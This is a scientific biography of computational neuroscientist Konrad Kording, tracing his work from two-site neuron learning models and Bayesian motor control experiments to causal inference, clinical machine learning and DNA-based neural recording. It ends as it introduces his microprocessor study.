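# Konrad Kording: a scientific biography, from Bayesian motor control to NeuroAI at Penn

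## Physics and learning neurons in Heidelberg and Zurich, 1993 to 2002

Konrad Paul Kording (also spelled Körding), born in 1973, is a German computational neuroscientist. Computational neuroscientists use mathematics, simulation and data analysis to study how nervous systems work. Kording trained as a physicist and became known in London in the early 2000s for experiments showing that human movement follows Bayesian statistics. He then built a laboratory in Chicago, and in 2017 he moved to the University of Pennsylvania as a Penn Integrates Knowledge (PIK) professor, a post that spans at least two of the university's schools. The University of Pennsylvania's *Konrad Kording* lists his appointments in neuroscience at the medical school and in bioengineering at the engineering school.

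| Years | Post | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1996 | Physics student | Heidelberg |
| to 1997 | Physics student (diploma) | ETH Zurich |
| to 2001 | Doctoral student in physics | ETH Zurich, Institute of Neuroinformatics |
| 2001–2002 | Postdoctoral researcher | Collegium Helveticum, Zurich |
| 2002–2004 | Postdoctoral researcher | University College London |
| 2004–2006 | Heisenberg Fellow | Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
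| 2006–2017 | Assistant professor, later full professor | Northwestern University and Rehabilitation Institute of Chicago |
| since 2017 | PIK professor | University of Pennsylvania |

The Heidelberg dates come from Kording's CV. The ETH dates have better support, since his University of Pennsylvania medical-school page, *Konrad P Kording, PhD*, and the other Penn profile both list a diploma in 1997 and a doctorate in 2001. Some online biographies differ. Academic Tree's *Konrad P. Kording*, a page in a user-edited genealogy of researchers, lists him as a graduate student of Rodney Douglas in Zurich from 1999 to 2003. But it also places him in London from 2002, so the 2003 end date is hard to believe.

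His doctoral supervisor was Peter König. On his current homepage, Kording Lab, he describes the thesis as simulations of groups of neurons and calculations of how their properties could best match the statistics of the world. He used the simulations to study how a neuron might learn, and the calculations to study why sensory neurons have the properties they do. After the doctorate, Kording stayed in Zurich for a year at the Collegium Helveticum, an interdisciplinary institute, where he worked on philosophy of science and on natural scenes, which are images of ordinary surroundings rather than laboratory patterns.

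### Credit assignment and the missing variable

Neurons connect at synapses, and modellers call the strength of a synapse its weight. A learning rule specifies how the weights change. The classic rule, which the psychologist Donald Hebb published in 1949, strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. A real brain could plausibly use Hebb's rule because it needs only information that is present at the synapse, but the rule changes weights regardless of whether the change is useful.

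That gap is the problem of credit assignment: working out which of the many connections in a network should change, and how, to improve its output. Backpropagation, the standard method of training artificial neural networks, solves the problem with calculus. Suppose neuron j receives activities aᵢ through weights wᵢⱼ, adds them up to xⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ, and responds with aⱼ = f(xⱼ). If E is the network's error, then

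∂E/∂wᵢⱼ = δⱼ f′(xⱼ) aᵢ, where δⱼ = ∂E/∂aⱼ.

Both aᵢ and xⱼ are available at the synapse, but δⱼ, the effect of the neuron's activity on the error, is harder to obtain. For a neuron deep inside the network, it has to come from the layer above, as δⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ f′(xₖ) δₖ. Error signals therefore travel backwards, layer by layer, and each weight changes slightly in the direction that lowers E.

Each neuron in such a scheme must therefore keep two numbers separate, its activity and its δ, because δ is used only for learning and should not affect the signal the neuron passes on. Textbook model neurons have one place where inputs add up and one output, which is a large part of why many researchers considered backpropagation unbiological. In *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning with Two Sites of Synaptic Integration*, Körding and König (2001) pointed out that real cortical neurons have at least two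 places where inputs add up, and so at least two variables. They used this to implement backpropagation, along with a learning rule that needs no teacher. Their work showed that a neuron can hold the second variable, but not whether cortex uses it this way, a question Kording returned to much later, when deep networks had made it pressing.

### The neuron with two sites

Pyramidal neurons are the most abundant neurons in the cerebral cortex. Each has basal dendrites (input branches) around its cell body and a prominent apical dendrite that reaches up towards the cortical surface. In *Neurons with Two Sites of Synaptic Integration Learn Invariant Representations* (2001), Körding and König drew on recordings by the physiologist Matthew Larkum and colleagues, who had measured voltage at the cell body and at two points on the apical dendrite of the same cell. A small current far out on the apical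 dendrite had little effect on the voltage at the cell body. A larger one set off a calcium spike, a slow and long-lasting surge of voltage, which reached the cell body a few milliseconds later and triggered a burst of ordinary spikes. If the cell body fired at the same time, a current otherwise too weak could also set off a calcium spike.

Other experiments, on slices of hippocampus, suggested that bursts are what lets synapses strengthen. Put together, these findings give the apical dendrite a way to switch learning on. The model turns that into four steps:

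1. Input from the senses, or from lower cortical areas, arrives at the basal dendrites. The neuron combines it, subtracts the average activity of its layer, and fires at the resulting rate, A.
2. Input from other parts of cortex, whether neighbouring patches or higher areas, arrives at the apical dendrite. The potential there is D = (weighted apical input) + αA, where α sets how strongly the neuron's own firing spills over.
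3. The neuron with the largest D in its group has a calcium spike, and the others have none. The biological excuse for this winner-take-all step is that a single inhibitory neuron can block calcium spikes in its neighbours.
4. Only the winner learns. Its weights move a small step towards the current input pattern, so the same pattern will drive it harder next time. A small correction gives neurons that have not won for a long while a better chance.

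In the model, the apical input affects only whether the neuron learns from its current sensory input, not the neuron's output at that moment.

Körding and König built a network with two streams, representing neighbouring parts of the visual field. Each stream had a 10 by 10 grid of inputs, a middle layer of 50 neurons and a top layer of 4. The top layer of each stream projected to the apical dendrites of the top-layer neurons in the other. They presented a pair of light bars, one to each stream, 40,000 times. The two bars always had the same orientation, but their positions were independent.

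Middle-layer neurons, which got no apical input from elsewhere, came to respond to particular bars in particular places, while top-layer neurons came to respond to one orientation wherever the bar lay. Activity in the other stream carries information about the shared orientation but not about the local position. A top-layer neuron therefore tends to win for the same orientation at every position, and Hebbian learning ties all those positions to it. The network learned this without labels because each stream in effect supervised the other.

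Körding and König tested whether the second site was necessary by running a control with ordinary neurons that mixed both kinds of input at one site. With weak input from the other stream, the one-site neurons did not properly become indifferent to position. With stronger input they did better, though still far worse than the two-site neurons, and 60% of their activity then came from the other stream, so they no longer detected anything local. With stronger input still, the activities diverged. The paper's best argument is that a one-site neuron has to trade accurate reporting against correct learning, and a second site removes much of this conflict. However, the two sites have to be kept functionally separate. When α rose to about 1, so that a neuron's own firing counted for as much as its context, the learning of invariance broke down in the two-site neurons too. Körding and König pointed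 out that physiologists could measure α.

The same rule worked with other teaching signals. With a single stream, a slowly decaying apical potential and bars that rotated gradually, the recent past replaced the second stream. When König and Kording instead connected ten extra units that responded to position regardless of orientation, the top layer learned to do the same. So the apical signal, as well as the stimuli, determines which information a neuron keeps or discards. Learning orientation and position at the same time worked less well. When one neuron came to represent a position, that position dropped out of its neighbours' receptive fields, leaving them only partly invariant.

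The model also learned slowly. At the lowest rate tested, the two streams needed about 13,500 presentations to reach a correlation of 0.75. The model used average firing rates rather than spike times, and it left out the burst that a calcium spike adds to the neuron's output. In a real cell, this burst would let context leak into the signal. Because Körding and König had assembled the rule from physiology, they could not state mathematically what it was optimising.

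### Films from a cat's head

The natural-video studies instead began by specifying a goal, a normative approach that Kording kept for most of his later work. A normative model derives what a nervous system should do to solve a problem well, and researchers then compare this with what it does. The studies sought to explain complex cells in primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive input from the eyes. Simple cells in this area respond to an edge of a certain orientation at a certain place, and their response depends on whether the edge is light on dark or dark on light. Complex cells also prefer an orientation, but respond much the same if the edge shifts a little or its contrast reverses.

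The leading normative idea was sparse coding, in which each neuron stays quiet for most stimuli and responds strongly to a few. Sparse coding accounts well for simple cells. The Zurich group tried slowness instead. A tiger in view tends to stay in view, while the image of its stripes keeps moving across the retina. A neuron whose response changes slowly is therefore more likely to signal something important, such as the tiger's presence.

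To test this, they needed realistic moving input, so they fixed a small camera to a cat's head and let the animal explore outdoors. In these films, the orientation of a contour at a given spot persisted much longer than its exact position. The correlation over time for orientation took about 1.4 seconds to fall to a tenth, compared with about 0.16 seconds for position.

For *Extracting Slow Subspaces from Natural Videos Leads to Complex Cells* (2001), Kayser, Einhäuser and colleagues, with Kording as last author, cut 11,000 pairs of small patches from successive video frames. They adjusted five model neurons until their outputs changed as little as possible between the frames of a pair, relative to their overall variance. Without the comparison to variance, a neuron could have met this goal by never responding. Each neuron pooled four filters. After training, the filters of each neuron shared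 an orientation but differed in position, which made the neuron's response insensitive to small shifts. The effect vanished when the group shuffled the frames, so it depended on their order. The neurons were also insensitive to contrast, but squaring the filter outputs guarantees this, and Kayser and colleagues stated that the network had not learned it.

A larger study, *How Are Complex Cell Properties Adapted to the Statistics of Natural Stimuli?* (Körding, Kayser and colleagues, 2004), quantified the resemblance. It simulated 100 neurons, each of which squared the outputs of two filters and added them. The objective rewarded responses that stayed stable over 40 milliseconds and penalised neurons for duplicating one another. Most neurons developed two striped filters a quarter of a cycle apart. As a bar drifts across such a pair, one squared output rises while the other falls, so their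 sum hardly changes. The group then reran an earlier sparse-coding model on the same cat videos.

| Property | Real complex cells | Slow model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of orientation tuning | 56° | 38° | 37° |
| Spatial-frequency index | 46.9 | 51.9 | 40.5 |
| Modulation by a moving grating | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Aspect ratio of receptive field | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.73 |

The slowness model matches real cells clearly better on the last two rows, including modulation, which measures insensitivity to position. Both models are too sharply tuned for orientation, by about the same amount. The near-perfect 0.41 deserves some caution because the figures for model and real cells do not measure quite the same thing. Model neurons of this type respond to a moving grating at twice its frequency, while real complex cells do so only to a limited degree. Körding and colleagues discussed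 this and chose the comparison that best separates complex from simple cells. They also noted that the soft round window they applied to each patch could have helped make the receptive fields round.

*Extracting Slow Subspaces* had left open how far slowness and sparseness amount to the same thing. *Slowness and sparseness have diverging effects on complex cell learning* (2014) compared them in otherwise parallel models, using natural movies as well as shifted, rotated and scaled images, and found that they lead to substantially different receptive fields. This result counts against the view that either principle can explain complex cells. But it does not support the stronger conclusion of 2004, that only slowness adequately explains them, because slowness alone produced something close to a Fourier transform, which describes the whole patch in waves, whereas real cells respond to small regions.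 The round window may have influenced the earlier results more than it seemed.

Kording and colleagues proposed a test in animals. If young animals grew up under a strobe light flashing around ten times a second, their complex cells should develop badly while their simple cells stayed largely intact. That would show whether the adaptation happens during an animal's life or over evolution. Kording had tried to record electrical signals from living neurons himself. On an older version of his site, the Bayesian Behavior Lab's *Konrad Paul Kording*, he wrote that he had graduated despite "failed electrophysiological experiments", on the strength of his simulations and natural-scene statistics. The publication list there has many papers of that kind, including work on sparse codes for sound with David Klein and on rat whiskers with Verena Hafner. It also includes a method for tracking cats' eyes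 without touching them. The complex-cell study used other laboratories' recordings for its comparisons with real neurons. In London, from 2002, Kording ran his own experiments to test normative models on people.

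## Bayesian motor control in London and at MIT, 2002 to 2006

In London, Kording joined Daniel Wolpert's group at the Institute of Neurology, part of University College London (UCL). Wolpert, whose lab is now at Columbia University, studies how people control their movements. The CV on his lab's site lists grants from 1996 onwards for sensorimotor integration, the way the nervous system combines what it senses with the commands it sends to the muscles. In the timeline on the Bayesian Behavior Lab site, Kording recalls learning statistics and machine learning from Peter Dayan, Maneesh Sahani and others at Gatsby, UCL's computational neuroscience unit.

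In 2004 he moved to MIT to work with Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist who models human reasoning with Bayesian statistics. He spent the second of his two years there as a Heisenberg Fellow, funded by the German Research Foundation. Besides models of behaviour, he worked on topic models, statistical methods for finding what a text is about, and helped apply them to conversations among several people.

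### Combining a prior with an observation

A tennis player has to judge where the ball will bounce before it does. Vision gives an imprecise answer, but an experienced player also knows that balls tend to land in some parts of the court more than others. Körding and Wolpert (2006), in *Bayesian decision theory in sensorimotor control*, used this example to introduce the terms. The prior is what the player believes before seeing the shot, and the likelihood is how probable the visual information would be for each possible bounce. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the belief that results:

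p(x | o) = p(o | x) p(x) / p(o),

where x is the true position and o the observed one. If prior and likelihood are both Gaussian (bell-shaped), the posterior is Gaussian too, and its peak is a weighted average:

x̂ = αo + (1 − α)μ, where α = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₒ²).

Here μ is the mean of the prior, σₚ its standard deviation, and σₒ the standard deviation of the sensory noise. When the observation is less reliable, α is smaller and the estimate is closer to μ.

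Suppose that a cursor appears on average 1 cm to the right of the hand, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, and that on one trial a person sees it 2 cm to the right. If the visual uncertainty is also 0.5 cm, then α is one half and the best estimate is 1.5 cm. The estimate is smaller than the shift the person sees because a true shift of 1.8 cm with a visual error of +0.2 cm would look the same as a shift of 2.2 cm with an error of −0.2 cm, and the smaller shift is more common. Relying on vision alone would give a mean squared error of 0.25 cm², twice that of the Bayesian estimate.

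### The hidden cursor shift

The experiment that made Kording well known used these same numbers for the prior. In *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (*Nature*, 2004), Körding and Wolpert had ten people make 2,000 reaching movements each. They pointed with the right index finger at a target about 20 cm away, while a mirror hid the arm and a cursor represented the fingertip. As the finger started moving, the computer hid the cursor and shifted it sideways by an amount drawn on each trial from a Gaussian with a mean of 1 cm to the right and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. The cursor reappeared for a tenth of a second halfway to the target. When asked afterwards, all ten people said they had not noticed the displacement.

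That brief glimpse came in four versions. On half the trials people saw a small, sharp sphere. On a sixth they saw a cloud of 25 translucent spheres with a standard deviation of 1 cm, on another sixth they saw a cloud twice as wide, and on the rest they saw nothing. They saw where the cursor had ended up only on the trials with the sharp sphere.

Körding and Wolpert compared three strategies. A person who compensated fully for the sensed shift would hit the target on average at every level of blur, and more blur would only scatter the endpoints more. A Bayesian would miss on average by (1 − α)(x − 1) cm for a true shift of x cm, so the line relating miss to shift would get steeper with blur and always cross zero at 1 cm. The third strategy was to learn by trial and error a direct mapping from what one sees to how far to correct, without representing the prior or the uncertainty. On sharp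 trials this could produce the same behaviour as the Bayesian strategy. But learning a mapping requires knowledge of the final error, which people never got on blurred trials, so they could only apply the mapping learned on sharp ones. The slope should then be the same at every level of blur.

The slope rose at each step of blur. With no glimpse at all, people pointed 0.97 cm to the left of the target on average, almost exactly cancelling the mean shift. From the slopes, Körding and Wolpert worked back to how uncertain each person's vision must have been. Putting their averages into the formula gives approximately these weights:

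| Glimpse of the cursor | Inferred visual uncertainty | Weight on the prior | Estimate if the sensed shift is 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.36 cm | 0.34 | 1.66 cm |
| Narrow cloud | 0.67 cm | 0.64 | 1.36 cm |
| Wide cloud | 0.80 cm | 0.72 | 1.28 cm |
| None | – | 1 | 1.00 cm |

Six other people then completed 4,000 trials over two days with a prior that had two peaks 4 cm apart. Their errors followed the curved pattern that a two-peaked prior predicts, and the best-fitting separation was 4.8 cm. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment provided, because the blur never varied and people saw the end of every movement. They could therefore have learned a curved mapping without representing the two peaks, a possibility that only the first experiment excludes.

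The first experiment did not show that people weigh the two sources optimally, and Kording and Wolpert claimed only a qualitative match. The uncertainties in the table come from the behaviour they are meant to explain. Kording and Wolpert wrote that a quantitative proof would need a separate measurement of sensory uncertainty, which is hard to get because even newcomers to the task bring some prior with them. *Motor control is decision-making* (Wolpert and Landy, 2012) describes a later experiment of the same type in which other researchers did measure the likelihoods. People again relied more on the prior as their uncertainty grew, but not by the optimal amount. The first experiment still showed that people learn the statistics of a new task without noticing, and that they take account of how reliable their vision is. *Bayesian Integration in Force Estimation* (2004), which Kording and Wolpert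 wrote with Shih-pi Ku, tested whether people also use priors when they estimate forces.

### What an error costs

Choosing a movement requires both a posterior and a loss function, which defines how bad an error of a given size is. Most models of movement relied on the assumption that this loss grows with the square of the error. In *The loss function of sensorimotor learning*, published in *PNAS* in 2004, Körding and Wolpert instead measured the loss function.

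Wolpert and Landy explain the logic with a choice between missing a target twice by 2 cm and missing it once by 1 cm and once by 3 cm. If the loss is the squared error, the first option is better, with a total of 8 against 10. If the loss is proportional to distance, the two are equal. If it grows with the square root of distance, the second option is better, because a 3 cm miss then adds little more loss than a 2 cm miss.

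Körding and Wolpert inferred such preferences from people's behaviour rather than asking people to state them. They gave people a task with a skewed distribution of errors and observed where they placed the distribution relative to the target. If a gun sends four shots out of five 1 cm to the left of the aim and the fifth 4 cm to the right, the shots are on target on average, so a person who minimises squared error will leave the aim alone. A person who minimises plain distance will move it 1 cm to the right, which puts four shots on target and the fifth 5 cm away. Körding and Wolpert changed the skew and inferred the loss function from how people adjusted.

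The loss rose roughly with the square of the error for small errors but less steeply for large ones, so a few large misses did not determine where people aimed. This makes sense for a nervous system that sometimes meets extreme events, and squared error is a reasonable approximation as long as errors stay small. The *Nature* result with the one-peaked prior hardly depends on the exact loss function, because the mean, median and peak of a Gaussian coincide, and any sensible symmetrical loss function leads to the same estimate.

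In another study from 2004, Kording, Wolpert and three colleagues had volunteers choose repeatedly between pushing hard for a short time and pushing more gently for longer. Kording and Wolpert reported that the cost function for effort derived from these choices was fairly complicated and differed from the predictions of every known model. They added that such measurements would be useful only if a cost function from one type of movement could predict others.

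### One source or two?

The London experiments assumed that the glimpsed cursor was related to the hand. In everyday life, a sight and a sound may come from the same object or from two unrelated ones, and combining them helps only in the first case. At MIT, Kording and Tenenbaum began to treat judging whether signals share a source, known as perceptual causal inference, as a Bayesian problem. (This differs from causal identification, the researcher's task of establishing causes from data, which Kording worked on later.) The main paper, *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007), came out after he had left for Chicago. Tenenbaum was a co-author, and Ladan Shams of UCLA was the last author.

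Let xᵥ and xₐ be the sensed positions of a flash and a sound, and let C be the number of sources. If q is the prior probability of a common source, Bayes' rule gives

p(C=1 | xᵥ, xₐ) = q p(xᵥ, xₐ | C=1) / [q p(xᵥ, xₐ | C=1) + (1 − q) p(xᵥ, xₐ | C=2)].

To find p(xᵥ, xₐ | C=1), the model computes the probability that a single source at each possible position s would produce both sensations, then averages over the prior for s. With two sources, it does this for each sensation separately and multiplies the results. A large gap between flash and sound counts against a common source, because one source would need an improbable amount of noise to produce it.

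The model estimates where the sound is in each case and averages the two estimates, weighting each by the probability of its case. Vision therefore shifts the perceived sound towards the flash when the two are close, and this effect weakens gradually as they move apart. Earlier "forced-fusion" models combined the cues however far apart they were.

Twenty students at the California Institute of Technology took part in the test. On each trial they got a visual pattern, a burst of noise through headphones, or both at once, for 35 milliseconds. The positions ran from 10° left to 10° right in steps of 5°, and the students pressed one button for where they had seen something and another for where they had heard it. Körding and colleagues discarded one student, who could barely locate the sounds. With four parameters the model accounted for 97% of the variance in 250 response frequencies, against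 56% for forced fusion. Fits to individual students favoured it as well:

| Model | Log likelihood relative to causal inference |
|---|---|
| Causal inference | 0 |
| Prior of Roach and colleagues | −18 |
| Prior of Bresciani and colleagues | −22 |
| Always separate | −25 |
| Always combined | −311 |

The two models in the middle also let sight and sound influence each other, but through a prior that other researchers had proposed without deriving it from causes. Both fit much better than forced fusion does, and so does the model that never combines anything. This is because the fitted parameters leave a common source uncertain even when flash and sound coincide. Hearing was more than four times less precise than vision, and q was only 0.28. With the average values, the formula puts the probability of a common source at about 0.39 when a student senses both stimuli straight ahead, and at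 about 0.08 when the student senses one 10° to the left and the other 10° to the right.

A stranger result came from an earlier experiment in which people had also reported whether they perceived one source or two. When they perceived two, they placed the sound too far from the light, as if vision had repelled it. Körding and colleagues showed that the model produces the same bias without any repulsion built in. Hearing is noisy, and people tend to report two sources on trials where noise has pushed the sensed sound away from the light, so the average sensed position on those trials is too far from the light. The model explained 87% of the variance in these biases. This result is better evidence for the model than its close fit to the button presses, since nobody would have built a forced-fusion model that could produce the effect.

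### Adaptation at several timescales

The other line of work from MIT concerned changes in the body. A tired muscle produces less force for the same command but recovers within minutes, while injury or growth changes the relation between command and force for weeks or permanently. When a movement goes wrong, the nervous system should therefore estimate how long the cause of the error is likely to last. Kording developed this idea with Tenenbaum and Reza Shadmehr, who studies motor learning at Johns Hopkins University, in *The dynamics of memory as a consequence of optimal adaptation to a changing body* (2007).

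In their model many disturbances act on the body at once, each with its own timescale τ. From one movement to the next, a disturbance d fades a little and receives a random push:

d(t+1) = (1 − 1/τ) d(t) + noise.

The learner observes only the sum of all the disturbances, plus sensory noise, and must divide each error among them. It attributes a sudden error mostly to the fast-changing disturbances, so it corrects quickly and soon forgets the correction. If an error persists over many movements, the learner gradually attributes it to the slow-changing ones.

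The model accounts for some findings about eye movements. Experimenters can train a monkey to make its rapid eye movements too short or too long by shifting the target while the eye is moving. If they train it one way for a long time, then briefly the other way until its eye movements look normal again, and then leave it in the dark, the first adaptation partly returns without further training. In the model, the eye movements look normal because a slow correction in one direction and a fast one in the other cancel. The fast one fades sooner in the dark, so the effect of the slow one reappears. The remaining slow correction also helps explain why animals relearn an adaptation faster than they first learned it.

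The explanation is simple, since forgetting and relearning both follow from one estimation problem. But Kording and his co-authors assumed the range of timescales and the noise at each timescale instead of measuring how real muscles drift.

### The dispute over Bayesian models

That kind of freedom became central to a wider argument. A Bayesian model needs a prior, a likelihood and a loss function, and a researcher who can choose all three after seeing the data can make almost any consistent behaviour look optimal. Wolpert and Landy give an example, though they do not intend it as a criticism. In one reaching task, a drifting background made people's endpoints scatter more in one direction than in the other, and people did not allow for this when they chose where to aim. Their behaviour was suboptimal, but it was effectively optimal for someone who firmly believed that the scatter was the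 same in all directions. Wolpert and Landy count this as a discovery about people's assumptions, but a sceptic will reply that no result could then have counted against the theory.

Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011) that many Bayesian models left out psychological mechanisms and were built with little effort to measure the environment to which behaviour was supposedly adapted, though they did not reject Bayesian models. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis were harsher in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), arguing that modellers often adjusted priors, likelihoods and loss functions to fit the results and seldom tested whether a simpler non-Bayesian rule would do as well.

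Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater and two colleagues replied the same year, in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs*, that the critics had misdescribed what Bayesian modellers were trying to do. They argued that Bayesian statistics is a framework for building models, and that researchers test the models, not the framework. They also objected that Bowers and Davis had not compared the Bayesian approach with a specific alternative. Their point about frameworks is fair, but modellers still have to show that each model could have failed.

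By that standard the *Nature* experiment does well. Körding and Wolpert imposed the prior themselves, and two of their three strategies could not match the observed pattern at any level of visual uncertainty. The sight-and-sound study is more open to criticism, because all four of its parameters come from the fit. Körding and colleagues checked for overfitting by fitting half of each student's data and predicting the other half, with almost no loss of accuracy. That shows the model was not fitting noise, but it does not show that 0.28 was the right prior for these students to hold, because nothing outside the fit constrains that number.

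Kording limited his claims about optimality from early on. The 2007 paper on causal inference says that the nervous system need not be optimal in all circumstances, and that good solutions should be expected mainly for problems that matter in everyday life. In 2014 he published a review, listed by the Bayesian Behavior Lab as *Bayesian statistics: relevant for the brain?* Behaviour alone cannot answer that question, since a system can act as if it followed Bayes' rule without any neuron representing a probability.

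Brain imaging has since added some evidence for the causal inference model. Rohe and Noppeney (2015), in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, scanned people while they located sights and sounds. Activity in visual and auditory areas fitted the assumption that the sights and sounds had separate sources, and activity further up, in the posterior intraparietal sulcus, fitted a common source. Activity matched the full causal inference model only at the next stage, in the anterior part of the same sulcus. The model therefore describes some brain activity as well as button presses, but this match does not yet show how neurons do the calculation.

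As of 2026 the general dispute is unresolved, but the causal inference model is widely used. *Crossmodal interaction of flashes and beeps across time and number* lists successful applications to ventriloquism, the size-weight illusion and the rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own. A recent review, *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, calls the behavioural evidence in humans and other primates strong. Much of that evidence shows that integration weakens gradually with distance. This rules out forced fusion, but a non-Bayesian rule that simply trusted vision less at larger distances might produce the same pattern. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* examines the sensory noise and the priors, which Bowers and Davis said modellers could adjust to suit their data.

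## Rehabilitation, neural data and the microprocessor study in Chicago, 2006 to 2017

In 2006 Kording moved to a joint post in Chicago as an assistant professor at Northwestern University and a researcher at the Rehabilitation Institute of Chicago, a hospital that became the Shirley Ryan AbilityLab in 2017. He writes in the timeline on the Bayesian Behavior Lab site that he started mostly with motor control and its use in rehabilitation, but couldn't suppress his interest in neural data for long. Between 2006 and 2009, funders rejected 22 of his grant applications in a row, which he says taught him to write them better. The run ended in 2009 when he won his first R01, the standard large research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). He got tenure in 2010.

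### Blaming the body or the world

Kording's motor research continued his work at MIT, where he had modelled how long the cause of an error is likely to last. Max Berniker, who worked with him in Chicago, added the question of where the cause lies. If a reach goes wrong because the arm is tired, the correction should apply to everything that arm does, but if the cause is a heavy tool, the correction should apply to whichever arm holds the tool and stop when the person puts it down.

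In *Estimating the sources of motor errors for adaptation and generalization* (2008), Berniker and Kording modelled a learner who keeps estimates of both the body and the world and updates them after each movement. Reduced to a single movement in one dimension, the idea is simple. Let the error be e = b + w, where b comes from the body and w from the world. If both are Gaussian with mean zero, the best estimate of the body's share is

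b̂ = e σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²),

where σ_b and σ_w are the standard deviations the learner expects. Suppose someone misses by 3 cm and expects the world to vary twice as much as the body. The formula then assigns 0.6 cm to the body and 2.4 cm to the world. The person should carry over the 0.6 cm when using the same arm elsewhere, and the 2.4 cm when using the other arm in the same place.

Earlier models of adaptation described how quickly people correct errors, but researchers had to add separate assumptions about how a correction spreads to other movements. In Berniker and Kording's model, the spread follows from the learner's estimate of what caused the error, and they showed that the model reproduces many published findings on generalisation. Its results, like those of the 2007 model of a changing body, depend on how much variability the learner is assumed to expect.

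Kording and Kunlin Wei also asked when an error is worth learning from. If a gust of wind carries off a tennis ball, for example, the player has no reason to change their stroke. In *Relevance of error* (2009), Wei and Kording argued that very large errors are more likely to have such outside causes, so people should correct a smaller fraction of each. People did this in their reaching experiments, whereas the usual models assumed that the correction grows in proportion to the error.

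### Phones, careers and inflated accuracy

Northwestern University lists mobile phones and games among the lab's tools for improving diagnosis and rehabilitation. A doctor could use a phone to track how much a patient moves between appointments, provided that software can identify the patient's activity from the phone's motion sensor. In *Using mobile phones for activity recognition in Parkinson's patients* (2012), Mark Albert, Kording and two colleagues collected phone data from 18 healthy people and eight people with Parkinson's disease. They trained classifiers to distinguish walking, standing, sitting, holding the phone and not wearing it.

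The classifiers identified 92.2% of the patients' activities correctly when the training data included other recordings from the same patients. When Albert and colleagues tested the method on patients left out of the training data, accuracy fell to 75.1%. It fell to 60.3% when they trained only on healthy people, because people with Parkinson's move differently. The 75.1% figure is the most relevant to a clinic, which would usually be dealing with new patients. Kording, Sohrab Saeb and others later warned about this problem more generally in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (2017). They reported that almost half of the studies they reviewed had tested software on people whose data were also in the training set.

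By then one of Kording's own predictors had met a similar objection. A scientist's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. In *Future impact: Predicting scientific success* (*Nature*, 2012), Daniel Acuna, Stefano Allesina and Kording used data on more than 3,000 neuroscientists to predict it. Their formula for five years ahead was

h₊₅ = 4 + 1.58√n + 0.86h − 0.35y + 0.06j + 0.2q,

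where n is the number of papers, h the current index, y the years since the first paper, j the number of different journals, and q the number of papers in five prestigious journals. Take someone with 16 papers in ten journals, one of them prestigious, an h-index of 8 and six years of publishing. The formula predicts an h-index of about 16. Across the neuroscientists, such formulas accounted for 92% of the variance one year ahead, 67% at five years and 48% at ten.

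Orion Penner and colleagues applied the same kind of model to 762 careers in physics, biology and mathematics in *On the predictability of future impact in science* (2013). They pointed out that an h-index can never fall, so a scientist who has 30 today will have at least 30 in five years. Much of the apparent success therefore came from predicting citations that already existed. Mixing career ages inflated the apparent accuracy further, since a veteran will predictably still be ahead of a beginner. When they separated scientists by career age, the predictions were least accurate for young researchers, which is a serious problem for a tool meant to help with hiring because committees mostly need forecasts about the young.

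### More neurons and a molecular tape

Ian Stevenson, a doctoral student in the lab, worked with Kording on methods for inferring from recorded spikes how neurons influence one another. These methods depend on recording many neurons at once. In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011), Stevenson and Kording collected published recordings from five decades and found that the number of neurons recorded simultaneously had doubled about every seven years.

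They asked how this growth would affect the analysis. A tuning curve, which relates one neuron's firing to a stimulus or a movement, does not change when the experimenter also records neighbouring neurons. With more neurons, models of their interactions can become more accurate but also much more computationally demanding, because 100 neurons have 9,900 possible directed connections and 200 have 39,800. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, credits them with anticipating today's data volumes, which laboratories can handle only with scalable processing and quality control.

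Even with exponential growth at this rate, it would take about two centuries to get from recording a few hundred neurons to recording the roughly 86 billion in a human brain. Kording therefore became interested in a method that would not need a wire or a microscope for each neuron. The proposal, which he developed with George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, Ed Boyden, a neuroengineer at MIT, and Adam Marblestone, then a doctoral student with Church, was to have each cell record its own activity in DNA.

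The recorder would be a DNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA. Polymerases make mistakes at a rate that depends on the concentration of certain ions around them. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so an enzyme that made more errors at high calcium would leave a stretch of errors in the copy. The position of those errors along the strand would show when the neuron was active. Researchers would sequence the DNA from all the cells afterwards.

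The group's first measurements, published in 2012, were encouraging, but they were made in a test tube and used manganese, which is not the ion that signals a neuron's activity. A polymerase called Dpo4 made about 2% more errors for each additional millimole of manganese per litre. Enzymes also work at varying speeds, so copies that start together gradually get out of step, and a position on the strand becomes an unreliable measure of time. In *Statistical Analysis of Molecular Signal Recording* (2013), Joshua Glaser, Kording and colleagues calculated that a recorder about as good as natural polymerases could compare activity between experimental conditions. Recording single spikes would probably require sophisticated engineering of the enzyme.

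The NIH funded the work in 2013 with a grant for high-risk research. In 2021 Namita Bhan, Keith Tyo and colleagues, including Kording, Church and Boyden, reported a system using a different enzyme, which adds bases to a DNA strand without copying a template. It could date a single change in calcium to within a minute over an hour. That is too coarse to time a spike, which lasts about a thousandth of a second, and these experiments also took place outside living cells.

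### The microprocessor as a model organism

Even if the DNA tape had worked perfectly, someone would still have had to interpret the recordings, and Kording came to doubt that neuroscience had the methods to do so. He and Eric Jonas, a computer scientist then at Berkeley, had written an algorithm that sorts neurons into types from their connections and other properties. They could not know whether such an algorithm finds what matters in a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. They decided to try the standard methods on a microprocessor, whose workings they did know.

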